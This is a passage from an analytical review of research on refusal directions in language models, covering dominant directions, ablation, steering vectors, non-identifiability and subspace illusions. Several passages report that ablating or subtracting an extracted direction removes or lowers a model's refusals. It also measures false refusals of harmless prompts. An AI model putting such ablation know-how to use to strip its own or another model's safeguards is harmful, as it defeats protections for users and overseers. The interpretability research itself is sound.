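If fine-tuning had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I and b would be zero. Pan and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to W − I, which gives perpendicular directions ranked by how much of the change each accounts for.

The highest-ranked direction in each layer is called the dominant direction. In later layers, it predicted refusal with high accuracy. Removing the dominant direction of layer 25 eliminated the fine-tuned model's ability to refuse. When the experiment used supervised fine-tuning, one direction was enough to describe the change in each of the first ten layers, and the number needed peaked around layer 20.

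Pan and colleagues then traced the smaller directions back to words in the prompts. One direction in layer 14 responded to hypothetical or fictional framing and reduced the dominant direction's component in layer 25. Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play prompts, and increased that component. When they removed another direction from layer 14, the model stopped refusing one type of adversarial prompt but still refused the others.

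These results show several directions contributing to refusal, but these directions differ from Wollschläger and colleagues' independent ones. The smaller directions help determine the component along the dominant one, so they would fail the test for representational independence. A supporter of the single-feature view could accept this structure, because the model might use many features of a request to decide whether to refuse and still represent the decision along one direction.

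Pan and colleagues also argue that the usual refusal vector is an aggregate of several safety features. In early layers, this vector predicted refusal better than the dominant direction did. The best of the top 100 directions in each layer came closer to the vector's accuracy, although all 100 had a cosine near zero with it. Low cosines are compatible with an aggregate, because a vector with a cosine of 0.1 to each of 100 perpendicular directions lies entirely in the space they span, but they are also compatible with a vector that lies mostly outside that space. That is possible because, as Pan and colleagues note, their method can miss features the model had before fine-tuning, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct already refused plainly harmful requests.

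It is also somewhat unclear what the dominant direction represents. In their appendix, Pan and colleagues describe the supervised fine-tuning targets as labels that classify each prompt as safe or unsafe, so in that version of the experiment the direction may track the classification of a prompt rather than the decision to refuse it. A second version, which trained the model to prefer refusals over harmful answers, produced changes spread over more directions in the final layers.

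### Counting the dimensions that refusal needs

If refusal depends on several directions, ablating a larger subspace should suppress it better than ablating a single vector. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) estimates such subspaces with a kernel method. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many dimensions are necessary. They call a behaviour t-dimensionally steerable if, under both addition and ablation, control over it improves up to t dimensions and hardly improves beyond that. They tested subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B.

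For refusal of harmful requests, one dimension was enough in both models. Wang, Miehling and colleagues extracted directions using clustering, principal component analysis (PCA) and singular value decomposition, all applied to the differences between activations on harmful and harmless prompts. More than one method produced an effective direction, and they conclude that distinct directions can give comparable control. With a single cluster, clustering gives the difference-in-means vector. Singular value decomposition gives nearly the same vector when the mean difference is large compared with the variation around it, so similar results from these two methods are weak evidence for distinct directions. PCA is more informative because it subtracts the mean difference first. Its direction worked in Qwen but not in Llama.

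Refusal can therefore have several effective directions even if it has only one effective dimension. If several directions can each suppress refusal almost completely, ablating a second one adds little. This is compatible with Wollschläger and colleagues' results, because the independent directions whose effects added up in Gemma 2 2B were each too weak to suppress refusal fully.

However, ablating the subspace extracted from harmful and harmless prompts had little effect on refusals when a system instruction told the model to refuse every request, including harmless ones. This suggests that refusing on instruction relies at least partly on different directions. The result would also make sense if the usual vector represents harm, since ablation would then have nothing to remove from a harmless request.

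Wang, Miehling and colleagues looked for directions for this more general refusal by comparing refusals with helpful replies to the same harmless questions. Even five-dimensional subspaces did not give reliable control, and the researchers infer that general refusal has a much richer geometry. Their results suggest that the problem may instead be where they took the activations. In Llama, ablating these subspaces was also ineffective on harmful requests, although one direction from the other contrast set was enough to suppress those refusals, so having too few dimensions cannot explain that failure. The researchers took the activations from the end of a completed reply, so the directions may describe text the model has already written and have little influence on its decision to refuse.

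Refusals also differ by subject and reason. Joad and colleagues extracted directions from 11 categories of refusal and found that the cosine similarity between directions was typically only 0.4 to 0.6.

### Several features or one feature with several dimensions

A subspace with several refusal directions could contain several one-dimensional features or a single feature that needs more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give a criterion for distinguishing them. They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts, a and b, that meet one of two conditions:

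- a and b are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b)
- the feature is a mixture of two cases that never overlap, one of which varies only in a while b stays at zero.

Latitude and longitude, for example, might be independent parts of a feature. A set of dog breeds, each with its own direction, might be a mixture, because a text that activates one breed's direction leaves the others at zero. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into independent parts or a mixture. Real activations rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how closely a feature meets them.

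Engels and colleagues give the circular pattern for the days of the week as one example of an irreducible feature. The horizontal and vertical positions of a point on a circle constrain each other, however the circle is rotated. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the layer's entire activation, which is good evidence that the models use the circle to compute their answers.

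There is no comparable evidence for refusal. Neither the cones nor the independent directions show that refusal is irreducible, and two independent refusal directions could even reduce to one under this criterion. For example, suppose harmful prompts have average components of (1, 1) along two perpendicular directions and harmless prompts have (0, 0), with normally distributed noise of the same size in each coordinate. After a 45-degree rotation, one coordinate contains the whole difference between the groups and the other contains only independent noise. The pair is therefore reducible by Engels and colleagues' definition, and only one of its two parts is related to refusal.

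Ablation could still show that the original directions act through separate mechanisms. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical and does not account for interventions. Activations along two directions can rise and fall together on every ordinary prompt because both respond to harm, even if different parts of the model use them.

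## The case that the vector is a by-product of the method

The single-feature and several-directions views both treat a successful intervention as evidence about how the model works. On the by-product view, it is much weaker evidence, because many vectors would have changed refusal and the extraction method determined which one the researchers found. One argument for this view is non-identifiability: researchers cannot use behaviour to distinguish between vectors that differ only in ways that don't affect the output. Another is the subspace illusion, in which intervening on a direction changes the output even though the model was not using that direction.

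### Non-identifiability

Venkatesh and Kurapath consider a vector v that researchers add to an activation x at one layer, with strength α. Later layers turn the activation into logits, the scores from which the model calculates the probability of each possible next token. If the change to x is small, the logits change roughly in proportion:

logits(x + αv) ≈ logits(x) + αJv

Here J is the Jacobian matrix, with one row for each vocabulary token and one column for each coordinate of x. Each entry is the rate at which that token's logit changes with that coordinate.

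Now suppose that Jv₀ = 0 for some vector v₀. Then for any number β,

J(v + βv₀) = Jv + βJv₀ = Jv

To this approximation, adding v + βv₀ has the same effect on the output as adding v, for any number β. Infinitely many vectors are therefore equivalent to v, and they can point in very different directions. For example, if the output depends only on the first two of three coordinates, the vectors (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 50) have the same effect, although their cosine similarity is 0.04.

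The vectors with Jv₀ = 0 form the null space of J. J varies between prompts, so testing more prompts can rule out some alternatives to v, but not those that have no effect on the output for any prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that language models have many such directions. The shape of J does not guarantee any, because a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives it far more rows than columns. Makelov and colleagues looked for a part of GPT-2 Small's residual stream after layer 8 that no later component reads, and found none. For the residual stream, the argument may therefore depend on directions that have weak effects rather than none.

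Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space from activations instead of from J, by running 200 prompts and counting the dimensions along which the activations varied appreciably. The count was 57 to 63 out of 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5 3B. They treated the remaining dimensions as having no effect on the output, but acknowledged that they did not verify this directly. Adding a direction along which activations never vary can still change the output. Also, if each prompt contributed one activation, the 200 activations could span at most 200 dimensions, so the method would have assigned about 95 percent of Llama's dimensions to the null space even if they affected the output.

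The argument is in one respect stronger for refusal than for logits in general, because researchers usually reduce each reply to a single number, such as the log-odds that it opens with a refusal. J then has only one row per prompt. Arditi and colleagues tested addition on 32 harmless validation prompts, so J has at most 32 rows. To a first approximation, changing the added vector along at least 4,064 of Llama-3 8B's 4,096 dimensions would therefore not change the measured result. Testing on another 100 prompts would still leave at least 3,964 such dimensions.

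The extracted vector is still not arbitrary, because each combination of contrast set, layer and token position gives exactly one difference-in-means vector, computed from the activations before anyone tests its effect. But its success in changing refusal is no reason to prefer it to the equivalent vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath accept that steering vectors reliably shift behaviour, and call the limitation "representational, not functional". It matters to someone who claims that the vector is the model's own representation of refusal, but not to someone who only wants to change how often the model refuses. They suggest that extra requirements, such as sparsity or independence, might single out one vector, but they did not test this.

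### Tests on five traits

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, but not refusal. For each trait, they computed a mean difference from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts and added it at the middle layer of each model. Classifiers then scored the replies for the trait. The researchers compared scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible.

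Their main test compared steering with v to steering with v plus a random perpendicular vector. Over ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. The scores also stayed close at up to three times the usual strength. With 50 random vectors, the averages for individual traits ranged from 0.08 to 0.29. Those for sentiment in both models and politeness in Llama exceeded the threshold. The random vectors had length 1, so they would barely have changed v if v was much longer.

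A separate test used perpendicular vectors of the same length as v and measured the logits directly. Adding these vectors changed the logits 85 to 105 percent as much as adding v did in Qwen, and 54 to 84 percent as much in Llama. The vectors were therefore not in the null space, which contradicts the strict version of the claim, under which the logits should stay the same.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different comparison, in which adding the perpendicular vector shifted the logits 27 to 53 percent less than replacing v with a random vector of the same length. But replacing v is a larger edit, because it also removes v. A random vector is nearly perpendicular to v, so the replacement changes the activations by about 1.41 times the length of v. If the logits were equally sensitive in every direction, adding the perpendicular vector would therefore shift them about 29 percent less.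 In Qwen, it shifted them 27 to 33 percent less.

They also compared the mean-difference vector with the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores differed by a d of no more than about 0.25. This might mean that very different vectors are equivalent, but the results are equally consistent with both vectors having only small effects on the scores. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so if both vectors had sizeable effects, the component should have pushed the trait the wrong way in roughly half of the ten comparisons.

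The last test used prompts that varied in topic and genre. Most differences remained small, but d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on prompts similar to those used for extraction. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers.

The experiments therefore support a weaker claim than the mathematical argument. Vectors that change the logits differently can score similarly on a coarse measure of behaviour. Refusal rate is also a coarse measure, so the same could happen with refusal, but the experiments don't estimate how many vectors would be equivalent.

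### The subspace illusion

The null-space argument applies to activation addition. Ablation can distinguish some vectors that addition cannot, because the amount it subtracts depends on the activation's component along the vector. Suppose the output is the second coordinate of a two-dimensional activation. Adding either (0, 1) or (1, 1) raises the output by 1. But if the activation is (4, 0), ablating (0, 1) leaves the output at 0, while ablating (1, 1) changes it to -2.

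To ablate (1, 1), scale it to length 1, which gives r = (1, 1)/√2. The component of (4, 0) along r is 4/√2, and multiplying this by r gives (2, 2). Ablation subtracts that vector:

(4, 0) − (2, 2) = (2, −2)

The output falls from 0 to −2, although the model was not using the direction (1, 1). The first coordinate has no effect on the output, and the second was 0 before the intervention. Ablation changed the second coordinate by an amount that depended on the first. Anyone who saw only the change in output could easily conclude that the model relies on (1, 1).

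Makelov and colleagues described this illusion for patching, which replaces the component along a direction with its value from another input. They split the misleading direction into a disconnected part, which differs between inputs but cannot affect the output, and a dormant part, which can affect the output but has nearly the same value on all ordinary inputs. Patching along either part alone does nothing. Patching along their sum uses the difference in the disconnected part to change the dormant part, which changes the output. The effect is largest when the two parts are mixed equally.

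They note that the same reasoning applies to an intervention of the form x − v(v·x), which is directional ablation except that v need not have length 1. They used it inside the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL to imitate edits to facts the model had learned. The effect almost vanished when they removed the disconnected part of v.

Makelov and colleagues expect the illusion to be common inside MLP layers. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP maps 3,072 hidden activations to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations cannot affect the output. On the task of choosing between two names, they found an effective direction in an MLP even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the direction's effect cannot depend on anything the MLP had learned. When they patched the whole MLP activation instead of one direction, the model's preference for the right name rose slightly.

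### The reply from Wu and colleagues

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term "illusion". They argue that nothing keeps natural activations out of the null space of later weights, so even a faithful representation will usually lie partly inside it. They therefore consider a large component in that null space normal, and no reason to dismiss a direction.

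To support this, they apply Makelov and colleagues' check to the three-coordinate network described earlier, which stores its input x as (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third. Everyone agrees that (0, 0, 1) is the right direction here, because the third coordinate carries the signal. Wu and colleagues split it into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. If the network runs on input 1 and the patch comes from input 5, patching along (0, 0, 1) gives an output of 5. Using only (0, 0.4, 0.2) gives 1.8, so the correct direction would fail the check.

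This result depends on the length of the remaining part, which is about 0.45, whereas patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it to length 1 would make the loss larger, but under the formula for patching, rescaling removes the loss and the output is 5 again. However, the rescaled check also accepts the misleading direction (1, 1, 0). This network's output depends on only one combination of the hidden coordinates, and patching along that combination always transfers the whole output. The example is therefore too small to show whether the check works in a real model.

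Wu and colleagues' criticism of the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. Patching along the MLP direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by nearly half, but changed the predicted name in only 4.2 percent of cases. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that a fall in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50 percent without changing the model's answer. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often share a task, so three components with this effect could together change the answer.

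The two groups agree about the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues found a direction there that changed the predicted name in 74.8 percent of cases, and Wu and colleagues obtained about 70 percent with their own search. Makelov and colleagues also found evidence inside the model, where the attention heads that steer it away from the repeated name write along this direction. Three later heads, which copy the correct name, read from a 192-dimensional part of the residual stream, and the direction's component within that part has 91 percent of the direction's full length. Makelov and colleagues recommend checking more than a direction's effect on the output, and searching for directions in the residual stream because every update at a token position passes through it.

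### Which refusal vectors are exposed

A difference-in-means vector cannot contain a dormant direction at the layer and token position where researchers compute it. If the two groups of prompts have the same mean on some coordinate, that coordinate of the difference is 0. Suppose harmful prompts give the activation (4, 0), harmless prompts give (0, 0), and the output depends only on the second coordinate. The difference is (4, 0), and ablating it doesn't change the output. With 128 prompts in each group, the sample means will typically differ by about an eighth of the coordinate's standard deviation even if the true means are equal, but these random errors are unlikely to point along a particular dormant direction.

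Vectors optimised for their effect, such as those that Wollschläger and colleagues found by gradient descent, lack this protection, because the search favours any component that changes refusal, even one that is the same on harmful and harmless prompts. Suppose that the first coordinate is 4 on every prompt and the second is t, the signal that the model uses. Ablating (1, 1)/√2 changes the second coordinate from t to t/2 − 2. This halves the signal but also subtracts a constant 2, so part of the effect is that of activation addition. Wollschläger and colleagues penalise changes to the replies on harmless prompts, which limits this problem but does not rule it out, because a harmless prompt that is already far from the threshold for refusal could move further away while the reply stays much the same.

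Difference-in-means vectors can also be by-products of the method, though they are partly protected against this. Arditi and colleagues compute the vector at one layer but ablate it at every layer, and it may contain a dormant part at the other layers. They also choose among candidate vectors by their effect on the model's behaviour, which is a limited form of optimisation.

A difference-in-means vector can also mix a coordinate that the model uses for refusal with one that it does not. Suppose that harmful prompts average (4, 2) and harmless prompts (0, 0). The second coordinate determines refusal, while the first reflects the subject matter and has no effect on refusal. The extracted vector is (4, 2), which has a cosine of 0.45 with the second axis. Ablating it has different results on different prompts:

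| Prompt | Activation | After ablation | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical harmful prompt | (4, 2) | (0, 0) | Falls from 2 to 0 |
| Refused, without the usual subject matter | (0, 2) | (−0.8, 1.6) | Falls from 2 to 1.6 |
| Usual subject matter, not refused | (4, 0) | (0.8, −1.6) | Falls from 0 to −1.6 |

On the typical harmful prompt, ablation removes the entire refusal signal, even though only 20 percent of the vector's squared length lies along the refusal coordinate. The subject matter accounts for the rest of the effect, because it accompanies refusal on these prompts. A vector can therefore suppress refusal completely on new prompts from the same sources and still be mostly a by-product of the contrast set. The mixture is visible only on prompts where subject matter and refusal do not occur together, as in the second row, where ablation removes just the 20 percent that the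 c² rule predicts. Transfer between languages does not separate the two, because translation preserves the subject matter.

### Random directions as controls

A simpler version of the by-product view is that any large enough disturbance of the activations would alter refusal. Repeating the intervention with random directions tests this. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) reports this test on eight models with up to 27 billion parameters, from the Qwen3.5, Llama, Gemma and Phi families.

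They computed their direction by varying the word at the end of a prompt, rather than from the usual contrast between harmful and harmless requests. They used 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words, each with a harmful word and a neutral one, such as "bomb" and "garden". For every combination of prompt and pair, they appended each word to the prompt separately and subtracted the activation for the neutral version from the activation for the harmful one, using a late layer and the last two tokens before the reply. The direction is the average of these differences. Because both versions contain the same request, most of its content cancels out.

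Zhang and colleagues then tested this average on prompts and words they had not used to compute it. Subtracting 1.5 times the average from prompts with a harmful word appended lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 28 percentage points across the eight models. Adding the same amount to prompts without the word raised the rate by 4 to 39 points. Adding or subtracting half as much had smaller effects in the same directions.

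Adding or subtracting random vectors perpendicular to the model's refusal direction, and of the same length, changed the refusal rate by at most 2 points. This is a fair comparison because every vector shifts the activations by the same amount. Ablation would be a less fair test, because activations usually have only a small component along a random direction, so ablating it removes almost nothing.

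Two vectors of equal length can still disturb a model to different degrees. For a stricter control, Zhang and colleagues increased the dose of one random direction in each model until it changed the next-token probabilities on harmless prompts as much as the model's own direction did. This took 1.7 to 4.7 times the dose. The model's own direction still removed more refusal in all eight models, by 6 to 30 points. But random directions can also weaken refusal if they are large enough. Judging from their figures, the enlarged random direction removed about 11 points in the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and 14 in the 27-billion-parameter one, roughly half as much as the model's own direction.

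In Qwen3.5 4B, the researchers also tried the direction with its signs shuffled, scaled to have the same side effects. It moved refusal 2.8 points the intended way, compared with 8.3 for the intact direction and −0.5 for a random one. This suggests that the effect depends on how the coordinates combine, not just on a few of them being large.

When Zhang and colleagues subtracted three times the average difference in Qwen3.5 4B, the model's scores for following instructions and solving mathematical problems hardly fell, so the subtraction probably did not cause general damage. The refusal rate fell from 88.6 to 67.1 percent on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but only from 98.6 to 94.5 percent on harmful prompts. The direction thus affects false refusals more than justified ones, as one would expect on the by-product view if the vector was extracted from alarming words. However, the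 intervention covers only one layer and two token positions, so it may be too weak to reverse nearly certain refusals.

Random directions are a weak comparison for testing the two main arguments. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to any axis the model uses, so adding it barely changes the component along that axis. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector with a cosine of only 0.5 to the axis would have about 30 times the effect of a typical random direction, even though it differs greatly from the axis. The misleading direction (1, 1) in the earlier example would also outperform most random directions in a large space.

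A harder test uses other vectors from the model's own activations. In the replication by Wang, Wang and colleagues, the selected difference-in-means vector suppressed refusal far better than two other candidates. All three came from the same contrast set, so the differences in their effects must come from the layers and token positions where the researchers computed them.

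## How much the vector changes when the extraction changes

An extracted refusal vector can change with the layer, the token position, the prompts sampled, how the software is run, the kinds of prompt contrasted and the formula that turns activations into a vector. Changing one of these may only add random error, or it may make the vector measure something else. Cosine similarity can help distinguish these cases if researchers know the cosine between unrelated vectors and the cosine between two estimates of the same vector.

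### Reference values for cosine similarity

The cosine between random vectors is close to zero. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), random vectors had cosines below 0.05 in absolute value with vectors extracted from layer 20 of a Llama and a Qwen model. But the refusal direction and a vector for the model's persona had cosines of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so vectors for different properties can overlap far more than random ones do.

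One reason may be that activations vary mainly along a limited number of dimensions. Venkatesh and Kurapath counted about 60 in Llama 3.1 8B. Unrelated vectors in a 60-dimensional subspace typically have cosines of about ±0.13, compared with ±0.016 in all 4,096 dimensions, so a cosine of 0.1 or 0.2 between two extracted vectors is weak evidence that they share a feature.

The highest cosine to expect depends on sampling error. Let d be the true difference between the mean activations of two groups of prompts, and let V be the variance within each group, summed over all coordinates. The average of n prompts misses the true mean by an error with an expected squared length of V/n. Subtracting one average from another combines two such errors, so an estimate of d has a squared length of about |d|² + 2V/n. The errors in two independent estimates are unrelated, which leaves an expected dot product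 of |d|². The cosine between the estimates is therefore about

|d|² / (|d|² + 2V/n)

This value is the noise ceiling. If |d|² is 1 and V is 4, the ceiling is 0.80 with 32 prompts per group and 0.94 with 128. Two teams that each used 32 prompts per group would then get vectors with a cosine of 0.80, even though both were estimating the same difference. The cosine between one estimate and the true d is the square root of the ceiling, or 0.89 with 32 prompts and 0.97 with 128. The ratio of V to |d|² varies between models and layers, so researchers have to measure the ceiling in each setting.

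### New samples from the same sources

Joad and colleagues measured this in Gemma 2 9B, using a pool of 11,872 harmful prompts that the model refused and 8,048 benign prompts that it answered. They drew 100 small samples, each with 32 prompts of each kind. The vectors from these samples had an average cosine of 0.96 with the vector from the whole pool, and the lowest was 0.90. By the formula, two small-sample vectors should therefore have a cosine of about 0.96², or 0.92, which matches the figure the paper reports for separate estimates of this vector. The formula also implies that V is about 1.4 times |d|², so the ceiling would rise to 0.98 with 128 prompts of each kind.

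The formula also helps interpret the less stable Qwen3 8B directions in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. A cosine of 0.75 between estimates implies about three times as much sampling error, relative to |d|², as a cosine of 0.9. The two groups of prompts may be less well separated in the early-to-middle layers, where these low cosines occurred. The cosine of 0.94 between prompt sets in *RAS* comes from layers 22 to 30 of a Llama model, so it doesn't show how stable directions are near layer 12, where Arditi and colleagues found their vector for Llama-3 8B.

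In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) measured how quickly estimates of steering vectors in general stabilise as the number of activation pairs grows. He used 36 behaviours and layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat. For each behaviour, he computed a reference vector from 500 pairs, then repeatedly computed vectors from samples of 15 to 150 of those pairs. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity with the reference was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150.

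These figures overstate how stable the vectors are, because each subset is part of the reference sample it is compared with. After correcting for this overlap, a cosine of 0.9 between a 100-pair subset and the reference corresponds to about 0.76 between two separate samples of 100 pairs. For samples of 150 pairs, a cosine of 0.95 corresponds to about 0.86.

The vectors stabilised after fewer pairs for behaviours that were easier to steer. For the easiest behaviours, the difference within a single pair was typically about twice as long as the average of all the differences. For the hardest, it was more than four times as long, because the differences pointed in more varied directions and cancelled out more. If all the differences had the same length, a ratio of four instead of two would require about five times as many pairs for an equally precise vector.

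A vector can also stabilise after only a few prompt pairs because of something all the prompts share. When Braun's prompts began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour and stopped before the answer, ten pairs were usually enough to reach a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the reference vector. This may be because the repeated instruction added much the same difference to every pair.

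### Batched and one-by-one extraction

An independent replication on small chat models, posted to a forum in 2026, tested whether padding changes the vector. Batched extraction adds padding tokens to the shorter prompts, which might disturb the activations. In Qwen 1.8B Chat, vectors from batched and one-by-one extraction had cosine similarities above 0.95 at almost every layer, with a modest dip around layers 7 to 10. Ablating the vectors from one-by-one extraction gave slightly but consistently better results.

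Both runs used the same prompts, so sampling error cannot explain why the cosines were below 1. The difference is a small technical error, about as large as the difference between two good samples, so researchers who compare vectors should extract them the same way.

### Different categories of refusal

Changing the kind of request has a much larger effect. Joad and colleagues extracted vectors for 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B Chat. Six categories concern safety and content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four others contain requests that the model should not simply answer for reasons unrelated to harm:

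- "unsupported" requests, which exceed the model's abilities
- "humanizing" requests, which treat it as a person
- "incomplete" requests, which leave out necessary information
- "indeterminate" requests, which have no definite answer.

The last category comes from XSTest, a collection that mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that sound unsafe.

For each category, they computed the difference in means between 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 benign ones. They published the cosines between categories for Gemma, at layer 20 and the template token just before the reply. They describe cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 as typical, although only 18 of the 55 values fall in that range. The values run from −0.06 to 0.92. Averaging them within and between the two main groups gives the following pattern, with XSTest counted as a safety category:

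| Categories compared | Pairs | Average cosine | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safety or content policy | 21 | 0.71 | 0.39 to 0.92 |
| Both unrelated to harm | 6 | 0.64 | 0.46 to 0.80 |
| One from each group | 28 | 0.42 | −0.06 to 0.72 |

Joad and colleagues estimated the noise ceiling by drawing repeated samples within single categories. The average cosines were between 0.97 and 0.99. These values are somewhat too high because some samples overlap. For example, the hate speech category has only 47 usable prompts, so any two samples of 32 share at least 17. The 0.92 from the large pool is a safer ceiling.

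Even against this lower ceiling, the vectors for most categories differ by far more than sampling error. The vectors for hate speech and help with crimes, the pair with the highest cosine, are the exception: they are no further apart than vectors from two samples of the same prompts might be.

Joad and colleagues also recomputed the Gemma vectors with up to 128 prompts per category. Adding the new vectors to activations gave refusal rates within 4 percentage points of those from the original vectors, and they conclude that the directions are robust to sample size. The test was not very sensitive. For six categories, the original vectors already made the model refuse every test prompt, so a better vector could not have increased refusal. Seven categories also had fewer than 128 prompts. Adding any of the 11 vectors increases refusal in much the same way, so similar refusal rates are weak evidence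 of similar vectors. The cosines between samples are better evidence that 32 prompts are enough.

### What the shared benign prompts contribute

For ten of the 11 categories, the benign prompts come from a single pool in the WildGuardMix dataset. Using the same pool removes one source of variation between the vectors, but it also raises their cosines. For example, the refusal vectors for humanizing and incomplete requests both start at the mean activation on benign requests, and each ends at the mean activation for its own category. If these three points are equally far apart, the vectors meet at an angle of 60 degrees and have a cosine of 0.5, whatever the points represent.

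The categories all differ from the benign prompts in some shared way. That difference may be refusal, but it may also be anything else that distinguishes the benign pool, such as its style, so a cosine of 0.4 to 0.6 doesn't show that the categories share a refusal component.

Sampling error in the shared prompts can raise the cosines further. If two categories use the same 32 benign prompts, the same random error enters both vectors and adds V/n to their expected dot product. In the earlier example with V = 4, the estimated cosine would be about 0.10 even if the true vectors were perpendicular.

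The cosines in Gemma suggest that differences between datasets affect the vectors. In two safety categories, WildGuardMix and XSTest, the harmful and benign prompts come from the same dataset. The vectors for these two categories have average cosines of only 0.24 and 0.12 with those for the four categories unrelated to harm, which all come from the CoCoNot dataset. In the other five safety categories, the harmful prompts come from CoCoNot or SorryBench and the benign ones from WildGuardMix. The vectors for these five have average cosines between 0.43 and 0.64 with the same four.

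The general safety categories in CoCoNot and WildGuardMix give the clearest comparison. Both contain unsafe requests and use the WildGuardMix benign pool. The CoCoNot safety vector has a cosine similarity of 0.66 with the WildGuardMix safety vector, and an average of 0.64 with the vectors for the four other CoCoNot categories. It is therefore about as similar to vectors for other kinds of refusal in CoCoNot as it is to the vector for the same kind of refusal in WildGuardMix.

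Joad and colleagues point out that the vectors cluster by kind of refusal, not by dataset. This is true of the two broad clusters, since the CoCoNot safety vector has cosines above 0.8 with the vectors for all four SorryBench categories. The dataset could still contribute part of every vector. Alternatively, the unsafe requests in CoCoNot may lead to replies more like those in its other categories.

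Giving each type of refusal its own controls avoids the shared reference point. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses 213 matched sets of four prompts, with separate controls for refusals based on lack of knowledge and refusals based on safety. At every layer, the activations of the two controls were more similar to each other than those of the two refusal prompts were. The paper concludes from this that shared templates do not explain what the two types of refusal have in common.

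### Subject matter

The categories also differ in what the prompts are about. Joad and colleagues had a language model label the subject of every prompt without seeing its category, then grouped the labels into 18 subjects. Politics and law appeared in all 11 categories, and technology and health each appeared in ten. Joad and colleagues conclude that subject matter alone cannot explain the differences between the vectors. But the categories contain these subjects in different proportions, and those proportions affect a difference in means.

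They also rewrote the prompts behind some of the vectors to change the reason for refusing but keep the subject. Adding a vector from the rewritten prompts to Gemma's activations moved its stated reason for refusal towards the new one in four of six cases. The largest effect came from changing the reason from safety to capability, which raised the number of refusals citing the model's limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. The vectors therefore depend on the type of request as well as its subject.

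The forum author made the harmful and harmless prompts as similar as possible, generating 1,000 pairs that differed mainly in intent, such as one question about causing an allergic reaction with a meal and another about preventing it. In Qwen 1.8B Chat, the results were similar to those from unmatched prompts, so unrelated differences in subject matter apparently contributed little to that model's vector. Because the matched prompts still differ in harm, they cannot show whether the vector represents harm or refusal.

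### Harm and refusal in the contrast

Joad and colleagues investigated that question by sorting prompts according to whether they were harmful and whether Gemma refused them. The usual vector compares refused harmful prompts with answered benign ones, which changes both properties at once. It is the sum of two simpler differences:

(refused harmful − answered benign) = (refused harmful − answered harmful) + (answered harmful − answered benign)

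The first difference on the right-hand side compares harmful prompts that the model refused with harmful prompts that it answered. The second compares harmful and benign prompts that the model answered. The usual vector had a cosine similarity of 0.47 with the vector for refusal among harmful prompts, but only 0.10 with a vector that compares refused and answered benign prompts.

Sampling error cannot explain these low values, because separate estimates of the same vector agreed more closely, with a cosine of 0.86 for refusal among harmful prompts and 0.77 among benign prompts. Joad and colleagues conclude that the usual vector is specific to the contrast between harmful and benign prompts and is not a general axis of refusal.

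This weakens the claim that the extracted vector is simply the model's representation of refusal, because the model refuses in both cases. It weakens the claim less if the model refuses harmless requests for other reasons, such as a lack of ability. The result also depends on where the prompts come from. When Joad and colleagues built the usual vector from XSTest instead, its cosine with the vector for benign refusals rose to 0.39.

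### Splitting a vector into topics and rejection

If a vector mixes several concepts, it should be possible to separate them. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, tried this with vectors for unsafe content in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Like refusal directions, these vectors are calculated as a difference in means, but they are not refusal directions because the means come from activations on the unsafe and safe answers themselves.

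The researchers matched each activation from an unsafe answer with the most similar activation from a safe one, then subtracted the safe activation from the unsafe one. They used the resulting large set of difference vectors to train a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a dictionary of vectors and rewrites each input as a sum of a few entries. The dictionary had only 16 entries, and the network used about four for each difference. To find out what an entry represented, the researchers added it to the model's activations and had another language model describe how the replies changed.

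Many entries corresponded to topics, such as cyberattacks, explosives or disinformation. Others, found in both models and at both layers tested, made the model describe a request as illegal or withhold the requested details, which Hiramatsu and colleagues call rejection. At the earlier layer, removing a rejection entry from the overall vector clearly changed how both models responded to harmful requests.

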